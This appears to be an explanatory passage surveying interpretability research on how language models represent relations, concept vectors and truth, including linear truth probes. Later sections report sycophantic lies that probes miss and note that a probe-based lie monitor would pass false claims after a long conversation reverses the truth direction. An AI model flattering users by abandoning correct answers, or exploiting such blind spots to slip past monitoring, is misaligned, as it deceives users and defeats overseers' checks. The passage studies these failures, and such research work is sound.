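The first stage resembles a relational bottleneck that the model has learned for itself. To test it, the researchers used pairs of prompts with examples such as "cat dog cat" and "dog cat cat". Both end in "cat", but its role is A in the first and B in the second. They copied the activity of individual heads at this position from one prompt into the other. For a few heads, this moved the model's answer towards the other rule, which would not happen if their activity represented only the token. Similar tests identified the heads for the other two stages. When the researchers disabled the heads with the strongest effects, the probability of the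 correct answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling the heads with the weakest effects in the same layers had a comparable result only when almost all heads were disabled.

This is good evidence that the model uses these heads for this task, but the roles are not perfectly abstract, because the output of the first two kinds of head still contains some information about the particular tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain why language models, like people, often reason better about some subjects than about others. The evidence comes from only one model and one simple task. Although the tokens were random, all of them had presumably appeared in the model's training data, so the test involved new combinations of tokens, not new objects like the ESBN's unseen characters.

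### Varied data instead of a built-in bottleneck

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on a similar task to find out when such mechanisms form. For each network, they calculated the average difference in activity between ABA and ABB examples at the third token, then added this difference to the activity for a new prompt. The "flip rate" is how often this made the network give the opposite rule's answer.

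More varied training raised the flip rate. It was near zero with 200 training examples and reached 100 per cent with 100,000. The rate was zero with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5 per cent with 100 and close to 100 per cent with 500 or more. With 100 tokens, training on ten rules instead of two raised it from 5 to 95 per cent. Networks with small vocabularies first learned another way to solve the task, and their flip rate rose sharply only after much longer training.

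The researchers also created a spurious correlation by letting some tokens appear only in role A and others only in role B. When this applied to every token, the flip rate fell from 98 per cent to near zero, although the networks still did well on ordinary test problems. When the researchers then swapped the tokens' roles, networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed after fully biased training, but networks with larger vocabularies passed at every level of bias. The flip rate of 98 per cent without bias suggests that it was measured on networks with a vocabulary well above 100. If so, some networks with a flip rate near zero may still have passed the test with swapped roles, and a network might generalise without the mechanism that the flip rate detects.

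The architecture mattered much less. Transformers kept a flip rate of 90 to 100 per cent when the researchers removed features that seemed useful for handling symbols. A plain network with no attention had a flip rate in the same range, though it took about twice as long to train. A high flip rate shows only that a network represents the rule in a consistent way that affects its answers. Li and Webb acknowledge that they do not know how the plain network implements the rule.

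These results do not make a built-in bottleneck redundant, because the networks in the architecture comparison trained on five million prompts. The ESBN learned its identity rules from 8,640 problems with five characters, then applied them to characters it had never seen. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but a bottleneck seems to replace a large amount of varied data when the designer knows that only relations matter. The small transformers also reproduced only the first of the three stages in Llama, developing symbol abstraction heads but applying the rule without symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Li and Webb suspect that those heads require more varied rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies, but they have not tested this.

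## Concepts in language models across prompt formats

The prompts that revealed symbol abstraction heads in Llama all had the same format, but there are many ways to ask a language model for the same relation. One prompt might list "hot → cold" and "big → small" and then give "clean →". Another might list such pairs in French, and a third might offer four possible answers marked (a) to (d). The intended feature is the relation between the words (here, being opposites), and the format is context.

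In 2024, Eric Todd and colleagues described function vectors, which seemed to capture relations such as that between a word and its opposite. When a prompt shows a task through examples, a small set of attention heads carries much of the examples' influence on the answer. The function vector is the sum of these heads' outputs, averaged over many prompts for the same task. In an example from *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), adding the function vector for opposites while the model reads only "fast:" can make it output "slow". Function vectors also worked in prompts with other layouts, so researchers often assumed that they represent the relation itself.

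### Finding heads by effect and by similarity

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested this assumption with seven relations: opposites, synonyms, categories (apple → fruit), causes and effects (rain → wet), translation, past tenses and plurals. Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended in English, open-ended in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. There were 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, or 1,050 in total. They used four models, two from the Llama 3.1 family and two from the Qwen 2.5 family.

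To find the heads that drive the answer, the researchers spoiled the examples in a prompt. Nothing in "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →" suggests opposites, so the model is unlikely to answer "dirty". They then replaced the output of one head $a$ with its average output $\bar{a}$ from intact prompts, and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

$$\text{effect}(a) = P(y \mid \text{spoiled prompt},\ a := \bar{a}) - P(y \mid \text{spoiled prompt})$$

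This technique is called activation patching. The heads with the largest average effects make up the function vector.

The researchers looked for heads that represent a relation in the same way in every format by measuring how similar each head's outputs were for every pair of prompts. A head's score is the rank correlation between these similarities and a list with a 1 for each pair that shares a relation and a 0 for every other pair. Suppose there are four prompts, an open-ended and a multiple-choice version for each of two relations, opposites and translation. Of the six pairs, two share a relation and two share a format. A head that gives similar outputs only for pairs with the same relation scores 1, and one that does so only for pairs with the same format scores −0.5. The researchers call the sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs a concept vector.

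The two searches found mostly different heads. In all four models, the two top-five lists shared no heads, and the two top-20 lists shared at most four. The overlap was greater further down the rankings. In the smaller Llama model, which has 1,024 heads, the two top-100 lists shared 28, compared with about ten expected by chance.

Function vectors and concept vectors also represented different things. For the same relation, function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were almost at right angles. In the larger Llama model, function vectors from prompts of the same type had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.55 for concept vectors. Concept vectors therefore retained some information about the format but mainly grouped prompts by relation.

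### The opposite of "salty"

Opiełka and colleagues then tested whether the vectors could change a model's answer. Their test prompts mixed three examples of English opposites with two translations from English into French, followed by a new word. When the word was "salty", the larger Llama model gave a probability of 49 per cent to "sa", the beginning of the French translation, and only 2 per cent to "sweet". They added a vector $v$ for opposites to the model's activity $h$ at the last token:

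$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. These are the two tokens whose probability rose most, with the increase in percentage points:

| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
| French, open-ended | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53, "A" +1 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

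The function vector from French prompts made the model begin French words for "sweet", such as "sucré" and "doux". The one from multiple-choice prompts mainly produced the bracket that precedes each answer letter. The concept vectors favoured "sweet" in all three cases.

Across the seven relations, function vectors usually had a larger effect than concept vectors when they came from the same format as the test prompt. They often lost much of that effect when they came from another format, especially multiple choice. The effects of concept vectors varied less with the source format. Concept vectors also do not seem to determine the language of the answer. In a further test with Spanish prompts, concept vectors from English prompts steered the model towards Spanish opposites, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive).

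However, the formats in this comparison were not entirely new, because the researchers had selected the heads for consistency across the same three formats and had chosen the number of heads and the strength $\alpha$ by the average effect across them. In their 2025 experiments, which used fewer relations to select the heads, concept vectors from French prompts worked as well as those from English prompts, but those from multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect.

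### When the abstract representation is not in control

These results show that a model can have a representation that ignores prompt format without relying on it, so finding one is weaker evidence than it might seem that the model will handle new formats well. In Opiełka and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the concept vector often represented the correct relation even when the model gave a wrong answer.

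Success across formats also does not show that a model has a single representation of the task. A model trained on both open-ended and multiple-choice prompts might find opposites by using a separate version of the task for each format. It might then need further training to handle a third format. The experiments did not test this prediction, because the models had presumably encountered all three formats in training.

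The function vectors also carry some information about the relation, not only the format. When the researchers copied the output of single heads from multiple-choice prompts into spoiled open-ended English ones, the strongest head raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.23. In the other direction, from open-ended to multiple-choice prompts, no head had an effect above 0.02, so patching reveals little about what drives multiple-choice answers. In all six combinations of source and target format, none of the five most effective heads was among the top five for concept vectors.

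Concept vectors can influence the answer, as the "salty" example shows, but apparently only when the prompt contains examples of the relation. In 2025 tests of the larger Llama model without such examples, function vectors produced the right answer 58 per cent of the time and concept vectors 2 per cent. Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations. The concept heads may detect the relation while the function heads carry it out, or the concept heads may belong to a backup mechanism that the model rarely needs. Disabling the concept heads should harm ordinary performance if the first explanation is correct. If the second is correct, it should matter only when the main mechanism has failed.

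### "Previous" and "next"

Some relations may lack a shared representation. In 2025, Opiełka and colleagues also tested "previous" and "next" in three forms. One used familiar lists, as in "Monday → Tuesday", and the other two asked for the letter or word before or after a star in a jumbled sequence. No attention head scored above 0.16 for representing these relations consistently, while the best head for verbal relations such as opposites scored 0.75. Yet the larger Llama model was right 98 per cent of the time on the familiar lists and 62 per cent on the jumbled sequences.

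They then used letter-string analogies, which Douglas Hofstadter devised to study analogy in a simple setting. If "abc" becomes "abd", then "ghi" should become "ghj". Each prompt showed the alphabet to use, which was either the ordinary one, one with some letters moved, or a row of symbols. The model's accuracy was 35 per cent with the ordinary alphabet, 10 per cent with two letters moved, 5 per cent with five and zero with ten or twenty. With symbols, it was 15 per cent, compared with 10 for guessing. A model that applied "next" to whatever order the prompt showed should do about equally well with all these alphabets.

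This pattern suggests that the model relied on the memorised alphabet, but it does not show that the missing representation caused the errors. There seem to have been only 20 prompts per alphabet, so 10 per cent would mean two correct answers, and the model did poorly even with the ordinary alphabet. The search also measured only how similar individual heads' outputs were, so it could have missed a more complicated code for "next".

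### A direction for truth

Researchers have also looked for an abstract representation of whether a statement is true. They usually train a linear readout, called a probe, to score each statement from the model's internal activity. The results below are areas under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one gets 0.

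In early work, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark presented evidence that true and false statements differ along a single direction in a language model's representations, and that probes for this direction also work on new topics and sentence structures. But other researchers found that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained this failure with two directions. One separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated, while the other also separates them but flips when the statement is negated.

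The reversing direction plays the same role as the exclusive-or coordinate for coloured shapes. A probe trained on plain statements uses both the general direction and the reversing direction, so it works on negated statements only if the general direction is stronger. If the two are equally strong, the probe performs at chance, and if the reversing direction is stronger, it gets every answer wrong.

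In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found all three cases in different layers of one Llama model. In layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, and the general one for about 10 per cent. In layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33 per cent, and in later layers the general direction dominated. So a probe trained on plain statements classified such statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards, but had an AUC near 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10 and transferred well in the middle layers. Whether researchers find a general truth direction can therefore depend on which layer they study.

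### Harder statements and other kinds of lie

Transfer also failed when statements needed more steps to check. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on claims about two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". Its AUC was only 0.57 on similar claims about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city claims reached 0.82, so the first probe missed a readable signal. For arithmetic with three operations, by contrast, even a probe trained on the same task reached only 0.59 in one version of the prompt, so there was little signal for any linear probe to detect.

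Adding the question "Is the following correct?" before simple facts made the probe's direction almost perpendicular to the one found without it. But such instructions also improved some transfers. A probe trained on arithmetic with two operations transferred only weakly to simple facts without instructions, but its AUC averaged 0.96 over three prompts with instructions.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger Llama model on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but not on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. The probes also did not work when the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person. In that setting, Ying and colleagues count true statements as lies because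 they go against what the user expects.

| Source | Training data for the probe | AUC on the same kind | New kind | AUC on the new kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poulis and colleagues | Plain facts, early layers | near 1 | Negated facts | near 0 |
| Poulis and colleagues | Claims about two cities | near 1 | Claims about five cities | 0.57 |
| Ying and colleagues | One of the five kinds of truth | above 0.95 | Sycophantic lies | about 0.55 |
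| Ying and colleagues | Lies that defy expectation | above 0.95 | The five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |

The last result is partly due to the labels, because a probe trained to treat true statements as lies should do worse than chance at recognising truth.

### No shared direction, or a probe that missed it?

A probe can fail on a new kind of statement because the model represents truth differently for such statements, or because the probe learned something specific to its training set, even though a shared truth direction exists. Negation in the early layers is a clear case of the second failure, since the general direction was present but weaker than the one that reverses under negation.

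Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argue for the first explanation. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct in seven tasks, including trivia, biology and mathematics. The probes transferred between similar tasks, such as two sets of trivia questions, but mostly failed on dissimilar ones, and most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Probes trained on six tasks still did much worse on the seventh than probes trained on the seventh itself.

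Ying and colleagues object that poor transfer between two probes does not rule out a shared direction. When they trained one probe on all their data together, it did about as well in every domain as the best probe for that domain. They also question the use of ordinary cosine similarity, because two probes may differ mainly along directions in which the model's activity hardly varies. Their alternative weights the comparison by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

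$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the directions of the two probes. This is the correlation between their scores on the test data. It accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in transfer, against 56 per cent for ordinary cosine similarity. But it requires a probe already trained in the new domain, so it explains a failure better than it can warn of one.

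A joint probe's success does not show that the domains share a direction either, because the probe could be adding up separate directions for different domains. The readout that separated all four coloured shapes did this, although the red and blue steps were at right angles. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven tasks did about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes, and only slightly worse than each separate probe did on its own task.

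A shared direction should instead be tested in a domain left out of the training, and here the evidence is mixed. According to Ying and colleagues, Junteng Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that probes trained on one dataset lost about 25 per cent of their accuracy on others, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well to new tasks. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple facts generally did better on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself, which suggests that the two have something in common. Azizian and colleagues may have got their negative result because they used fewer tasks, or because they studied errors in the model's own answers, which the model may be unable to recognise.

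Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specific directions coexist. After removing the general directions from the model's activity, they could still find others that performed well in one domain and near chance elsewhere. In a smaller Llama model, steering along most of the specific directions made correct answers more likely relative to wrong ones, while steering along the general direction made them less likely. As with concept vectors, the more general representation was not the more effective one for steering, though the effects were small and the test used only factual questions, which may favour directions learned from facts.

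### Altered wording

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, changing the word order to resemble the speech of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained and tested each probe on the same kind of altered statement, so a probe's failure could not be due to a difference in format between its training and test sets.

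For simple statements in their original form, the probes had an AUC of at least 0.96 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The AUC fell as the wording became less like ordinary text, as it did with the other datasets and most of the other models. It fell about as steeply for questions the model normally answered correctly as for the full set. Translation had a strong effect even though the translated sentences had no higher perplexity than the originals. Some alterations may have damaged the meaning, which would lower the score of even a perfect probe, but the results suggest that the truth signal itself often weakens.

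Negation was the exception, because a non-linear probe trained on negated statements did as well as one trained on the originals. Haller and colleagues therefore attribute earlier failures on negation to the trained probes rather than to the model's representation.

### When a conversation reverses the direction

The text before a statement can also change how the model represents it. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that adding context changes both the direction and the size of the difference between the representations of true and false statements, and that these changes depend consistently on the layer. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found complete reversals in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

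The researchers first trained a probe on factual yes-or-no questions with no preceding conversation. When a short exchange introduced "opposite day", with examples of reversed answers, the probe began to score false answers higher than true ones. It may have learned which answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the true one. They therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data, so that only a direction that stayed the same when the answers were reversed would work.

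This new probe still failed in longer conversations. In one, the model's side of the dialogue contained increasingly extravagant claims about chakras and finally a claim to be a god. The probe still separated true from false answers to general science questions, but reversed the two on questions about the conversation's topic. The model's own answers changed similarly, with accuracy falling from 99 to 95 per cent on general questions and from 77.8 per cent to zero on questions about chakras. Science-fiction stories with equally strange content had much less effect.

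In a scripted dialogue where two models argued for and against their own consciousness, the scores switched back and forth with the speaker. Lampinen and colleagues think the representation follows the role the model is playing, rather than reflecting a lasting change in what it knows. This makes a probe unstable, because the same score stands for a true answer at one point in a conversation and a false one at another. A monitor that relied on the probe to flag false statements would pass the false claims about chakras and flag the corrections.
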